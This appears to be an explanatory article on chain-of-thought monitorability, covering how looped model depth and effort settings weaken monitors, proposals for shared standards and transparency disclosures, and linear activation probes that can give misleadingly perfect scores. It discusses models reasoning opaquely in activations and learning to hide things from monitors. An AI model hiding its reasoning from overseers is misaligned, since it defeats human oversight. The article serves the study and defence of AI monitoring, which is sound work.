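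Astra's results show that a limit's strictness depends on the measure. A limit on the score at equal length would be fairly lenient for Astra, since its longer chains are nearly as informative as Sol's, but the same limit at medium effort would be much stricter. If OpenAI set the limit only for monitors that see everything, better evidence from actions could hide a continuing loss of information in the reasoning, including evidence about motives. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a limit unless the company specifies the tests, the effort setting and what the monitor sees.

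Pachocki goes further than the system card by writing that OpenAI will hold back scaling on its own if necessary, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

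### A shared standard against opaque reasoning

If deeper loops make models better for the same cost, every developer has a reason to add a few more, and a company that limits looping on its own may lose ground to one that doesn't. Society, meanwhile, bears much of the risk. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, which he said needed careful technical specifications as well as political will. Others called for several laboratories to commit to avoiding neuralese. Korbak wrote that he would love to see such a commitment, and that the day a leading laboratory trained an unmonitorable model at full scale would be among the darkest of the AI era.

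According to Mills, Pachocki told reporters in September that OpenAI was discussing possible concrete standards with outside organisations. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, argued that every company has an interest in agreeing on limits, since nobody wants very capable models that could do severe harm undetected. Unreliable models are also likely to lose customers, according to the commentary, though perhaps not soon enough.

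Opaque serial depth is an attractive basis for a standard because a company can calculate it from a model's design before training begins. But a cap on depth would not be enough alone, because it could rule out the most opaque designs while ordinary improvements in pretraining kept making models harder to monitor. According to Pachocki, Astra's depth is at most twice that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, yet Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning.

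*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish results on how natural and how faithful a model's reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning. Developers would also let outsiders read the reasoning. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind yet makes all of these disclosures.

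The policy writer Dean Ball blamed the September panic on the lack of any trusted source of facts. He compared it to a world in which people argued on social media about a company's finances because nobody audited its accounts, and he called for laws requiring independent technical assessments of AI laboratories. The reports that companies must file under the European Union's code of practice partly meet this need. Constantin explains that each report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. But if a model reasons in its activations, those samples may contain the question and the answer without the reasoning that connects them.

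### Reading activations

The remaining proposal is to monitor the model's activations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, a definition broad enough to include activations.

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. Researchers collect runs that they have already labelled, for example as honest or cheating, and record the activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on at some point in the network. They then choose weights so that

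score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

is high for cheating and low for honest runs. A probe costs little to run and works even if the model writes nothing. Unlike a CoT monitor, it gives a reviewer a number and no account of what the model was planning.

Pachocki sees great value in combining the two approaches and training more powerful monitors with direct access to a network's internals. OpenAI is also looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability and to encourage monitorable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. It says it is uncertain whether any of this will preserve its confidence as models improve.

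An experiment on a tiny looped model shows how easily a probe can look better than it is. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained the model, which has 2.3 million parameters, on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop scored a perfect 1.0 at separating the relevant cases, meaning they always ranked a positive case above a negative one. Chance is 0.5.

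But probes on the model from before its reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input before it entered any loop. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The perfect scores were therefore no evidence that the probes had detected anything the model learned in that training or computed in its loops. Developers of activation monitors for large models will need similar controls, because a probe that only detects an opportunity to cheat will also flag honest runs in which the model did not take it.
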